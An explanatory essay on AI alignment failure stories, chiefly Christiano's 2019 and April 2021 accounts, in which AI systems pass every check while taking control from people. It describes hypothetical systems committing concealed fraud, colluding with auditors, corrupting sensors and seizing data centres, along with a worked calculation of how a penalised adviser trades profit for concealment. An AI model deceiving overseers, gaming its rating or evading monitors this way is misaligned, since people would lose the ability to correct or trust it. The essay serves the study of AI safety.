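# Stories from 2021 in which AI fails while every check looks fine

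## The 2019 account and the ideas behind it

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their builders and users want. Part of its literature consists of failure stories, which are short accounts of how the world might go if that research falls short. In one group of these stories, most from 2021, automated systems pass every check that people set, and incomes and safety figures improve, but people still lose control of their future. The group goes back to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a short post on the forum LessWrong.

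Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model team. By December 2021, when Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Christiano thought an AI catastrophe would probably not follow the usual picture, at least if AI spread widely through the economy first. In that picture, a single powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He asked what the world would look like if people failed to build AI that tries to do what they want.

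In the discussion under the post, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at about 10%, counting only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to.

### The terms

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano uses "alignment", or more precisely "intent alignment", to mean only that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned by this definition, since his motive is right and only his information is wrong. An assistant who knew everything about the employer's tastes but had no wish to serve them would not be aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise,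 because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine.

The training method that matters most for the stories uses human ratings. People score a system's actions after looking at them and at a prediction of what the sensors will show afterwards. A second program learns to predict those scores, and the developers then train the system to choose actions with high predicted scores. A cook who knows his diners only through their comment cards, and adjusts his recipes to match, learns in much the same way. He learns to make dishes that get good comments, which are usually but not always good dishes.

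A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime rates and officers' activity. The figures affect promotion and pay. Clarke reports that recorded crime in New York was down 80% in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. His source is a podcast, so the numbers deserve little weight, but officers clearly had a reason to record fewer crimes.

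Training can fail in two ways. Outer alignment is how well the training objective matches what the designers want. A company that wants loyal customers but pays its sales staff per contract signed has an outer alignment problem, even if the staff do exactly what the pay scheme rewards. The standard machine example is a program for a boat-racing game whose score counted power-ups. The program collected power-ups instead of completing the race properly. Inner alignment is how well a trained system's goal matches the training objective. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans use contraception. Researchers disagree about whether the distinction is sound, and Christiano himself wrote in 2019 that there is no clean line between a proxy that breaks down and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

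### Part I: you get what you measure

The first part of the 2019 account starts from the difference between persuading someone to do something and helping them find out whether they should. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever will persuade him. If I want to help Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice, meaning whether her election would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error will not work. I have to understand what I am doing and why it would turn out well.

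*What failure looks like* gives several pairs of goals in which one is easier to measure than the other, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime, or increasing one's wealth on paper and increasing one's effective control over resources. The measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions, as long as the results can be scored. Human thinking and talking about the future still do a good deal to steer society, but they become weak by comparison.

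Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why AI should make this worse, since human organisations also chase what is easy to measure and a generally intelligent machine should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to a few techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". He agreed that AI in general need not have this bias, and claimed only that the failure he described was the most likely one. Part I therefore depends on how people will actually build AI, and a different training method could weaken its argument.

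If the bias does hold, the proxies stop tracking what they stood for. Companies at first profit by delivering value to consumers, but eventually most of their profit comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. The police drive down complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing the people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while the public gradually loses the ability to see those problems. Investors own shares in ever more profitable firms, and when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers persuade them that they have succeeded when they haven't. Christiano returned to the investor example when he talked to Filan, describing a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and can't learn whom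 to hold to account.

For a while, people notice when a proxy has gone bad, improve it, and add restrictions against the latest abuse. Institutions have always had bad measures and have often corrected them, so the argument depends most on showing why such repairs would stop working. Christiano claims that they become too hard for human reasoning as the system grows more complex. People then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, which needs its own easily measured objective, perhaps one with a longer horizon, and so has the same flaw it was meant to fix. Eventually, large attempts to fix things meet the combined resistance of millions of optimisers, each pursuing some simple goal.

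In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", nobody can name the moment when the world went wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that something is off, and there are populist pushes for reform, but most are misdirected. Some states do slow down, and they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, because people really are getting richer and because the slow loss of control looks much like corporate lobbying and other familiar problems. Appearing prosperous is also one of the goals that the whole system optimises.

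Some early readers doubted that the failure described in Part I was likely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, another LessWrong post, offers a precedent from the early days of computing. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for linear optimisation in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. It prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. With vinegar removed, it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more rounds Dantzig gave up and ate by common sense. The precedent is less reassuring than it looks, because the faults in these diets were obvious and Part I is about plans whose faults people cannot see. Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint in 2019, that Part I described something that had already been happening for some time.

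### Part II: systems that seek influence

The second part is about systems with goals of their own. Training tries out vast numbers of policies (ways of behaving) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence, so training may keep such policies without anyone intending it. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but he found it very plausible that it would happen by default. Such systems make themselves useful and look harmless, and any test for harmlessness rewards those that are best at passing it. Once people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed together, the systems have less reason to behave as people want. A shock such as a war or a cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures, which Christiano calls "going out with a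 bang". Control could also be lost quietly, with military leaders issuing an order and finding that it is ignored. Richard Ngo later went back to the post for examples of what such systems would do, found them very vague, and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

### What early readers found unclear

Part I left readers unsure whether anyone dies. Dylan Matthews, who covered the post for the news site Vox, thought it described human irrelevance, not exactly extinction. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing invited such readings. He argued that every competitive army would consist of robots by that stage, so badly aligned systems would end up with military force that humanity could not overcome.

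Christiano granted that he had miscommunicated the end state, but he still defended Part I. He thought that if specifying goals were the only problem, developers could probably keep AI systems from killing people by fairly simple means, such as training them to take actions that should lead to videos people rate as acceptable. If the world went badly wrong, those videos would still look fine, and the problems would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. At the time, he thought only inner alignment problems gave reason to fear an AI that kills everyone.

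Shulman then challenged Christiano by quoting Christiano's earlier writing, in which a system trained on ratings of what its sensors show finds it far easier to control the sensors than to improve the world. Shulman asked whether the machines in Part I had come to pursue things in the outside world, such as corporate profits or the appearance of prosperity, and therefore left their own sensors alone. Christiano replied that in the most likely failures, people make enough progress to prevent crude sensor tampering for a long time, since most routes to it pass through stages at which a weaker AI could spot hints of it and rate the behaviour lower. His reply addresses when tampering would start but leaves open what the systems are pursuing.

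The post gave no timetable either, and Christiano conceded in the same thread that the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker. Clarke spent about 70 hours on his clarification, mostly during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He concluded that rapid change makes people more likely to notice the problem but less likely to be able to fix it in time. If change is too slow, people may ignore the warning shots (accidents that reveal the danger before it is too late), or there may be none.

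His main question was why anyone should expect the situation to be permanent. Part I has no extinction in it, so it counts as an existential risk only if humanity gets stuck. Clarke proposed five reasons why it might:

- Whoever gives up the proxy-chasing systems falls behind those who keep them.
- The people who profit from the systems lobby against limits.
- The case that all is well comes with figures, and the case against it rests on a vague unease.
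- Society grows as dependent on AI as it now is on electricity, and stops teaching people the skills to replace it.
- The systems resist correction, because correction would lower their scores.

He found several of these in the colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British at first left the Māori better off, and each tribe needed guns because its neighbours had them. By 1872 the settlers largely controlled the country's future. Clarke called such precedents far from decisive. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the piece for an alignment newsletter, thought that dependence and resistance mattered most.

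How strongly the systems resist depends on how far ahead they plan. Clarke imagined an automated police service told to minimise complaints by the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who file no complaints, but it would not run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. Vanessa Kosoy answered that nobody would stop at such limited systems, because anyone seeking economic, political or military gain benefits from machines that plan far ahead on open-ended problems. If she is right, the mild versions of Part I would not last.

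Clarke could not say how bad the permanent state would be. The possibilities he considered ranged from a slow extinction, like that of insects today, to fairly worthwhile lives in a world that falls short of what it could have been. He guessed that Christiano had in mind something near the better end, where human values keep some influence among many other forces. But he saw no clear reason why that was the most likely outcome.

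The following works of 2021 took the idea further:

- 7 April 2021: Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expects and inner alignment proves a surprisingly small problem.
- September 2021: an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning, with an employee who flatters his employer.
- 2 December 2021: Filan's interview with Christiano.
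- December 2021: the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge, with a vault under the watch of cameras.

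## What happens in the April 2021 story, stage by stage

Christiano wrote the April 2021 story a few months before he published it, and a similar story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) reminded him to post it. Critch posted his on 31 March 2021, and Christiano followed a week later. "Multipolar" means that many AI-powered organisations hold power instead of one. Critch imagines companies that hand management, and then nearly every other job, to software and robots. The companies come to trade mostly with one another, but they also sell people so many cheap goods that it is very hard to argue in court that they do any harm. Even their own board members can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines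 don't.

Christiano's story differs from what he expected to happen. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, meaning, for example, that he expected alignment to be at least this hard in only one or two futures in ten. He gave no figure for the combination. A commenter asked how the outcome could be worse than he expected if society was so competent. Christiano answered that he expected people to have much more time to work on the problem, and to get much further with it, than they do in the story. He called the piece informal and the latest in a long line of gradually improving attempts.

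The story's narrator is an American who says "we" and has an AI financial adviser and an AI-run factory. There are no named characters and no single villainous machine. Christiano imagined about three years passing between the world seeming somewhat strange and the singularity, the point at which technological change leaves people far behind. He thought that pace was a bit fast.

### The boom

Machine learning systems begin to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Some help write software and bring machine learning into new trades, and others design factories and the robots that will work in them. Financial systems choose which companies to invest in, using complicated forecasts and machine-made audits. Great numbers of power plants, roads and warehouses are built. Investors don't really know whether this is a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms under construction and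 are terrified of missing out.

The boom soon becomes self-reinforcing. Machine learning systems design new machine learning systems, test variations and order giant computing clusters. Automated funds pay for the clusters, and robots build them. New chip factories go up faster than ever before.

Defence contractors also use machine learning to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses it to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects automated systems to command the drones in a real battle, because two machine-run forces would fight too fast for people to follow. This scares the defence establishment, which no longer knows what a war would look like. Its top policy priority, though, is to keep the boom going as fast in the United States as in China, because a country that fell even a few years behind might no longer matter.

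People can still make sense of what they see. Many are making a lot of money, and it feels like the most exciting time in history. They could still stop the boom, but investors and the government want more of it.

### People start to judge by results

Until this point, developers could train a design system on people's ratings of its factory plans. That method now stops working because people no longer know exactly what the robots in a factory are doing, or why. They can't judge how a plan trades quality against cost and robustness, and they don't understand the constraints well enough to see why one robot design is better than another.

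People also stop being able to understand finance and defence. The case for an investment depends on claims about the state of the whole economy in six months, and most of these claims seem alien. A few are recognisable, such as a prediction about the price of electricity, but nobody can follow the reasoning behind them. Nobody can picture a war in which each side tries to shoot down billions of drones while jamming the other's communications, or a longer war in which each side tries to wreck the other's industry.

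People therefore stop assessing plans and look at results instead. Amazon pays its shareholders, factory goods sell well, people's investment accounts grow, and American cities come through elaborate war games unharmed. These are real checks, and a system that does badly on them loses out. But people now learn whether a plan was good only after someone has carried it out or simulated its outcome.

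### Three early failures and their repairs

The narrator's AI financial adviser puts the narrator's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The narrator finds out when trying to withdraw the money, which is gone. Financial regulators eventually shut the fund down, but people with bad AI advisers still lose a lot.

The narrator's factory fails next. It colludes with the auditors who assess the value of its output, and together they produce an excellent fourth-quarter report that isn't based on any real revenue.

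The last failure happens in a war game. Drones meant to defend a city let the enemy take it, on condition that they can corrupt the city's outgoing communications, so everyone outside keeps hearing that all is well.

None of this seems hard to fix. Developers had trained the financial advisers to increase the money in a client's account, and now they add a large penalty if an investment ever turns out to be a fraud. Suppose an adviser buys into a fund in March, the balance rises all summer, and the fraud comes to light in October. The adviser would previously have earned a good score for the summer, but now the October penalty outweighs it. There are enough examples of fraud for the systems to learn what it is, and they plan actions that nobody will later recognise as fraudulent.

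The repair for the factory is similar. If anyone later corrects an audit, the corrected figures replace the originals in the factory's score, and the factory also takes a big penalty. For the city, people stop relying on communications from it and add satellites and other indicators.

After these repairs, the systems treat an early sign of success as only a clue to the score that will eventually count. A high balance this month is worth little if an investigation next year would expose how the adviser achieved it, so the systems also work to make sure that nothing looks suspicious then. Each repair stops the kind of accident that prompted it, but the training method stays the same.

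### More auditors and more cameras

People keep strengthening the checks before anything worse happens. They audit the auditors. They have machine learning systems predict the readings of many sensors, so that anything even slightly odd should stand out. If someone threatens an auditor, a camera in the auditor's office or a recording of the auditor's email will show it. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record the tampering.

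People in this world also do a great deal of alignment research, much of it with the help of powerful AI assistants, but Christiano leaves it out of the narration. When the researcher Wei Dai asked why nobody in the story tries methods such as having AI systems debate one another in front of people, Christiano replied that developers do train the systems with such methods, or with better ones invented by then. The research does not produce an aligned system as useful as those already deployed.

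Meanwhile, the world the sensors have to cover grows more complicated. Automated factories now mostly make components for other automated factories. Automated research produces machines that hardly anyone understands, based on calculations that people can check only by experiment. Academics no longer try to contribute much to these fields. Instead, they study the machines AI has designed and try to work out what those machines mean for the future of industry.

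New industrial centres appear in regions where few people live. Most of what they make goes into further construction, several steps away from anything a person will use. Most people don't know what they own shares in, or why. Human chief executives still have their jobs, but they mainly decide what to delegate to the machines. They can talk as though they understand their companies because their AI assistants supply the talking points.

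Government keeps up unevenly. In some areas the rules stay the same and people find ways around them. Others are full of corruption, and in still others regulators adopt new policies at the urging of lobbyists who use machine learning. The people who command the automated army no longer understand it. Automated procurement systems choose its equipment, and fully automated contractors build it.

### The last chance to shut it down

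Many people are frightened by now. The narrator compares their situation to riding a train that is already going too fast to jump off and gets faster every month. But people could still shut the whole thing down. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or at least to leave them idle while experts find out what is happening inside.

No country can stop alone without accepting that its armed forces will become irrelevant. Machine learning systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. A reader asked why the countries don't use AI negotiators to arrange a joint halt, with AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. Christiano replied that he did not think this infeasible and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster, but the people in the story don't do it.

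They also have good reasons to carry on. Builders are putting up huge numbers of beautiful homes, the new products are excellent, and for the first time in a while society seems to be getting better for everyone. By 2020 people were already used to not understanding most of the world, and it is hard to say what harm that does as long as things stay on track.

People still remember the early accidents, and they know that a carelessly trained system will betray its owner at once if that earns it a good training score. Nobody uses such systems any more, since there is no reason to, but they still make people uneasy, especially in defence and AI safety. Nobody has yet seen how the automated armies would behave in a real war, which would be over very quickly.

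### The drones

Most people keep well away from the new automated economy, but drones are everywhere the law allows. Eventually, drones can do serious harm that is hard to trace to any person or company a court could hold responsible. Every city then needs automated defences. If a city's defences are missing or sloppy, drones come down to steal, kidnap and extort.

The danger the narrator describes never gets quite so bad, because people see it coming and try very hard to prevent it. Their solution is new regulations that make attacks easier to trace. Few people, if any, really understand how these regulations or the accompanying surveillance work. People do know that there are many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, and that someone will be held responsible if a drone flies into a city and causes damage. They can also see that they end up fairly safe.

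The regulations change what the machines are rewarded for. In effect, the reward function of every AI system in the world, the formula that turns results into a training score, now penalizes the harm that drones do. An AI system therefore avoids actions that it can predict it will be held accountable for. Other AI systems built and maintain the machinery that assigns the blame.

These arrangements last, and they get constant upgrades. They come to depend on dealings between autonomous corporations, automated regulators and automated police, and on complete inventories of everyone who could build a drone capable of killing. People understand the arrangements less with each upgrade. But people can still tell whether a proposed rule would make the American economy less competitive, and they strongly prefer rules that would not, so safety puts the country at little disadvantage in its race with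 China.

Wei Dai also asked what keeps people in such a world from being driven mad by a flood of AI-made propaganda. Christiano answered that most of them never see it. Automated systems read a message before its recipient does and explain what the sender is trying to achieve. People who want a stranger's attention usually have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so they can be penalized for attempted manipulation even when it is discovered late.

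### Treaties that nobody can read

States sign treaties to prevent the worst abuses. People can tell that the treaties work, at least to some extent, because nobody is dying, but they don't know what the treaties do. Academics discuss them and occasionally suggest a small improvement, much as a biologist today might study a complex organism with little hope of understanding it. One reader objected that people would get even the evidence of safety second-hand, from the news, and could miss terrible things happening elsewhere.

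No real war breaks out. Another commenter found this surprising, given how often wars have happened and how tempting a sudden technological lead might be. Christiano replied that he had mostly extended the recent trend. He added that a war might come before the rapid changes begin, and that the rapid part of the story would feel much shorter than the seventy years already passed without a major war.

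Everything outside human life keeps speeding up. People are better educated, healthier and happier by every measure they have. Extremely capable AI tutors explain the world to them, and they do learn, but far more slowly than the machines. They have resigned themselves to letting the changes continue and seeing where they lead. Most people are content, partly by design, since they would have chosen a different course if they could have predicted that this one would make them unhappy.

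People once designed better and better systems to watch for trouble. That work has also become too complex for people, and machines now do it.

### The watchdogs

By this stage people have built an enormous system to make sure no report of trouble ever comes in. While building it, they still understood what was happening in the world, so something was unlikely to go badly wrong without setting off a report. They also had more urgent worries.

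Now people can't tell whether their machine learning systems would try to prevent a systemic failure, or even predict one correctly. Machines have built the mostly new networks that carry and store the data, and have made and installed the sensors. Any enemy is invisible, widely scattered and extremely sophisticated. Only the accountability system stands in the way of someone who wants to raise a private army, and the only real goal of the AI systems that run it is that nobody ever reports a problem. To find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons, people have to ask another machine learning system, whose training has also favoured answers that cause no trouble.

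People have AI watchdogs trained to point out dangers, and for a while these work well. A watchdog can explain why something that looks minor is part of a larger threat that could one day cause real harm, and people act on the warning and prevent the harm.

The warnings lose their value gradually, with no particular day on which the watchdogs fail. Watchdogs trained to find frightening stories will find some whenever they are asked, and a number of those stories were false from the start. As the world becomes harder to understand, people lose the ability to pick out the true ones, and they eventually stop reacting.

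Investigations also fail. One kind of AI auditor looks into a warning and reports no problem. Another kind, trained to be more sceptical, always reports a problem but says it can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. So human investigators go to the factory and take it apart. They find huge numbers of robots and components they don't understand. They can follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain from one site to the next, but they never learn what it is for.

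People can still prevent disasters that the cameras would pick up. If a machine were about to seize power and cause one, the forecasts would show it, and people would stop the machine in time. People, and then the machines that continued their work, have done this so well that a visible catastrophe has become practically impossible.

### The seizure of the sensors

The systems for detecting trouble eventually break down completely, and no report shows it. Machines insert security flaws into the sensors and disrupt the communications between them. They destroy other sensors so fast that the destruction is hard to detect. They seize the data centres and replace the training data with what the narrator calls "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

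By the machines' standard, everything is now perfect, but the people are either dead or completely powerless. A reader asked Christiano which he meant, and whether people who didn't resist could go on living as the machines expected them to. Christiano thought two endings were most likely. In one, the machines kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors, because that is probably the easiest way to deal with them. In the other, the machines use a negligible share of their resources to keep people alive and happy, but without any power.

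Experts who have thought about it are not especially surprised. There was no sudden event that they could have prevented had they known about it. They never had a method for building better sensors. They could use existing sensors to design new ones or protect the old ones, but the machines doing that work were still aiming at something people could already measure. The only real improvements came from people who thought ahead about what might go wrong, recognised good new ideas, and told true warnings from false ones. This work had always been slow, and by the end it was hopelessly slow compared with the machines.

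## What the machines in the story are trying to do

At the end of the April 2021 story, people are dead or powerless, and by the machines' standard everything is perfect. It takes only a few symbols to write that standard down. Let *a* be a plan, such as a series of trades or a factory design. Let *s* be the state of the world after a machine carries out the plan, and let *o* be the record, meaning everything that sensors, accounts and reviewers hold about what happened. People, with help from AI, look at the record and score it. Their score is the hindsight rating *J*(*o*), and it includes later corrections. Each system picks the plan that maximises

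E[*J*(*o*) | *a*],

which is the expected hindsight rating if it carries out *a*. An expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the system thinks each one is.

People care about *s*, the actual state of the world. They want the money to exist and the city to be safe, and they look at the record only to find out whether this is the case. But the formula has no separate term for *s*, because people can't score what they haven't observed.

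A plan can raise *J* by improving *s*, so that the sensors record good results. A factory that makes better goods, for example, gets better sales figures and fewer complaints. A plan can also raise *J* by cutting the link between *s* and *o*, so that the record looks good whatever happens. The drones in the war game did this when they gave up the city and let the enemy corrupt its communications. The formula gives no extra credit for the honest method, so a system uses whichever method it predicts will get the higher rating, and a single plan can combine the two.

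A system in the story "tries" to get a good rating only in the sense that it predicts each plan's rating and carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. This requires no feelings or malice.

### The training method

In the story's appendix, Christiano says he assumes AI works roughly like an algorithm he calls the "unaligned benchmark". He had described it in 2018 as something for alignment researchers to compete with. The less useful a safe system is than the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety and use the benchmark instead.

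Developers train three parts of the system side by side:

- **A model that predicts observations.** It learns from the actual history of actions and sensor readings how likely each new reading is, given the actions so far.
- **A model of human ratings.** This is the program that learns to predict people's scores. To teach it, developers show people the sequences of actions that look most promising to the system.
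- **A search over plans.** This works roughly like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. One neural network suggests actions and another estimates how well things will go from a given point. The search looks ahead from there, using the observation model to predict what would happen and the rating model to score it. The networks then learn to predict what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses.

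An AI financial adviser of this kind would consider buying into a fund, predict the account balances and audit reports of the next few years, and estimate how the client would rate them. It would do the same for many other plans. Christiano gives the benchmark a small discount rate, so ratings far in the future count nearly as much as next week's. The adviser therefore has a reason to plan for an audit that is years away.

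The search makes covert plans more likely because the benchmark can find a fraud that nobody has ever tried, as long as its models predict that the results will look good. A system that only repeated what had worked before would first have to commit a fraud by chance. Christiano's examples are a system that works with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts a sensor, and one that places a copy of itself on another server to organise the corruption. He thought people would struggle to spot such plans even in a system no smarter than a human.

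Christiano considered avoiding the problem by asking people to rate whether humans remain in control. But raters can tell only whether people appear and feel in control. If that differs even slightly from real control, the system does best by taking real control for itself and leaving people with the appearance. Raters could wait to see whether people get what they want when they give orders, but then they have to judge whether the results are good. That means judging a whole world in the far future, after people have made many decisions about what kind of world they want. Christiano was confident that a world can look appealing on a screen without being good.

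The rating model, which learned from cases people scored, can also make mistakes. It may wrongly give a very high score to strange observations that nobody has ever seen. A system can produce such observations only if it controls much of what its sensors pick up. Developers can ask people to score the strange cases and train the model on the answers, or they can make the observations harder to tamper with. Christiano worried that if developers kept making tampering harder, a system might eventually be able to control the observations only by physically overpowering people.

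The story doesn't depend on every detail of this design. Christiano says it matters little how much the systems rely on planning or deduction, and that similar problems could arise with almost no learning. The story does require machine learning to work well over long periods, so that anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use it. People in the field have also proposed methods like the one he assumes. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a post that argues against one such proposal, quotes a plan to let users report how satisfied they are and to adjust a system's reward function to match.

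### What a penalty does to a fraud

A small calculation shows what the story's penalty for fraud can do. The numbers are only an illustration and don't come from Christiano. Suppose an honest fund earns the adviser 6 points, and a concealed fraud earns 12 as long as nobody discovers it. Before the repair, discovery costs the adviser nothing, so the fraud always scores higher. After the repair, an adviser whose fraud comes to light loses the 12 points and gets −100 instead. If *p* is the probability of discovery, fraud still scores higher when

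12(1 − *p*) − 100*p* > 6,

which is true when *p* is below 6/112, or about 5.4%.

A larger penalty lowers that threshold, to about 0.6% at 1,000 points and about 0.06% at 10,000. The threshold never reaches zero, so a fraud that the adviser is sure nobody will discover always scores higher than the honest fund. Still, the penalty helps a lot at first. A crude fraud with a 10% chance of discovery now has an expected score of only 0.8 points, so the adviser chooses the honest fund.

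But the adviser can change *p*. Suppose it gives up 3 points for better concealment, which cuts the chance of discovery from 10% to 2%. The fraud's expected score is then 9 × 0.98 − 100 × 0.02, or about 6.8 points, which beats the honest fund again. Without the penalty, the adviser would have had no reason to give up points for concealment.

An honest fund can also be mistaken for a fraud. Suppose this happens 1% of the time and the penalty is 10,000 points. The honest fund's expected score is then about −94, and a fraud scores higher if its chance of discovery is below about 1.06%. If the penalty is large enough, profits hardly matter, and the adviser picks the plan least likely to look like fraud later. The systems in the story end up with much the same aim.

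All of this assumes an adviser that aims for a high expected rating and calculates the odds. An adviser that had learned to avoid cheating its clients would never make that calculation.

### Three goals that fit the same training

Training scores what a system does in the cases that come up. Several different goals can produce the same good scores, so what the system does in a new kind of situation depends on what it learned. In the April 2021 story, every system generalises faithfully, meaning that it keeps trying to make things look good to people who have AI to help them judge, even in situations far from anything in its training. Christiano puts the word "correctly" in quotation marks when he describes this. The quotation marks are justified because the systems have learned what their developers trained them to do, but it still isn't what anyone wants.

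Christiano mentions two alternatives in the appendix. One is that a system might care about its own training signal. He describes a model that identifies with some copy of itself and cares about the data going into that copy. Under faithful generalisation, the financial adviser needs the client's account, the regulator's files and the news all to look right, because any of them could affect how people judge it later. An adviser that cares only about its own training signal needs the right numbers to reach the computers it runs on, so it has to seize only that hardware, not all the world's sensors at once.

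A system might also have an arbitrary goal that has nothing to do with ratings. It does well in training to gain power it can use later, as the influence-seeking systems do in Part II of the 2019 account. When such a system acts, it can leave the cameras working and let people see exactly what has happened to them, so long as they can't take back the resources it controls.

Christiano thinks that with either alternative, failure would usually come somewhat earlier than in the story and look a bit different. In the comments he went further, saying the systems would conspire to disempower people much earlier. One likely reason is that systems with these other goals need less to succeed. A system trying to keep a perfect record could lose a lot from a single accurate camera, so it has to wait until it can deal with all of them.

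Christiano thinks the alternatives to faithful generalisation leave more possible technical solutions but make it much harder to fix the problem with more or tougher sensors. Cameras don't help much against a system that behaves perfectly in front of them until it no longer has to. But developers didn't ask for its hidden goal, so a better training method might prevent that goal from forming. Under faithful generalisation, they would have to change what they ask for.

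*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction between specification gaming, where the designers' objective has a flaw they didn't foresee, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system pursues the wrong goal even though the objective was correct. The machines in the story are an extreme case of specification gaming. A system with an unrelated goal has misgeneralised, but correcting its goal to match the training objective wouldn't save anyone, because the objective in the story is flawed too.

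Christiano considers faithful generalisation one of the least realistic parts of his story. He expected some people, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find this particular failure extremely implausible. He told the story this way partly because he especially cares about outer alignment, and partly because he thinks the same failures make it easier for treacherous systems to succeed. When a commenter asked him to explain the link, he replied that people will deploy many systems to predict and prevent treachery. If people could follow events closely enough to survive the story, he said, they could probably also catch a treacherous system. He added that this might not hold if AI systems across civilisation failed in a cascade.

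Christiano said the machines aren't on the same team and compete all the time in ordinary ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King go after the same customers. The assumption also helps explain why they seem to be on the same team. A world in which every record looks good can satisfy all their goals at once, while systems with unrelated goals would have more to fight over. He had no strong view on whether the machines explicitly coordinate. He agreed with the commenter that some people in the story would build systems that don't try to look good to humans, but he thought these would add only a minority of the competitive pressure.

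### Critch asks what "outer" means

Critch, who wrote the story about runaway companies, asked Christiano to mark which events were failures of outer alignment. Critch couldn't tell whether the term applied to each machine or to all the machines together. He suspected that confusion about the term led researchers to think that solving alignment would be enough, on the technical side, to prevent an existential catastrophe.

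Christiano said that every machine in the story is intent-misaligned, meaning that none of them is trying to do what its operators want. Each machine looks for a plan whose outcome people will judge to be good in hindsight. Together they bring about a world that people do judge to be good in hindsight, so every machine achieves its aim. He said the story is not about machines that try to help but fail because of how they interact.

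Critch pressed him to name a machine and give a reason. Christiano's test was whether a machine takes actions that it can easily tell are contrary to what its operators want. He listed several:

- The adviser that picks the Ponzi scheme and the factory that invents its earnings know that their customers will be unhappy to discover this a few months later, and do it anyway.
- The watchdogs frighten or comfort people depending on what people ask for. Aligned watchdogs would sit down with them, explain how the sensors were likely to become corrupted, and suggest policies to prevent it.
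- The machines that build and defend the sensor networks deliberately put in weaknesses, for the benefit of attackers who will help to keep up appearances.
- The city's defence system makes its bargain with the invaders.
- The machines at the end hack cameras and seize data centres, although people don't actually care whether the cameras show happy pictures.

Christiano granted that Critch's worry about interaction has some force, since most of these projects involve many AI systems at once. But hiding a Ponzi scheme, for instance, requires a financial statement worded to deflect the auditor's attention, and in the story a particular machine writes it. That machine compares possible statements and picks one that will deceive, even though it can predict that the client will eventually object. Christiano concluded that it makes sense to work on what each component is trying to do. He also thought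 intent alignment would be enough to prevent the disaster in Critch's story, though not every existential risk from AI. The two men continued to disagree about how much weight to give coordination.

His test works best for the early frauds, because the customers do find out. Once the machines have seized the sensors, nobody complains, so a machine that predicts complaints will correctly predict none. That machine is misaligned only by the standard of what people would say if they understood what had happened. Few readers will doubt what they would say, but the machines in the story are trained only on the judgments people actually make.

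Christiano's explanation for the cameras and data centres was that people had set machines to optimise these indicators because they were useful proxies for being safe and happy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a similar problem in general terms in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix people's ends with the means they believe will serve those ends. A homeowner wants a working alarm for safety, but a system rewarded for a quiet alarm may treat the silence as valuable in itself.

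Christiano put the word "outer" in the title to flag his assumption about generalisation, and he suggested that Critch ignore it if it meant nothing to him. He considers outer alignment well defined only for researchers who first look for an objective that accurately reflects what people want, and then build an aligned system by optimising it. Most possible systems aren't built this way, and neither were the machines in the story, which came from the unaligned benchmark.

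### Turner's objection

The researcher Alex Turner thinks this plan is a mistake. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) quotes the interview in which Christiano explained the two steps to Filan. In the first step, people develop an objective that captures what humans want. In the second, they build a system that has adopted that objective and pursues nothing else. Turner argues that both steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary.

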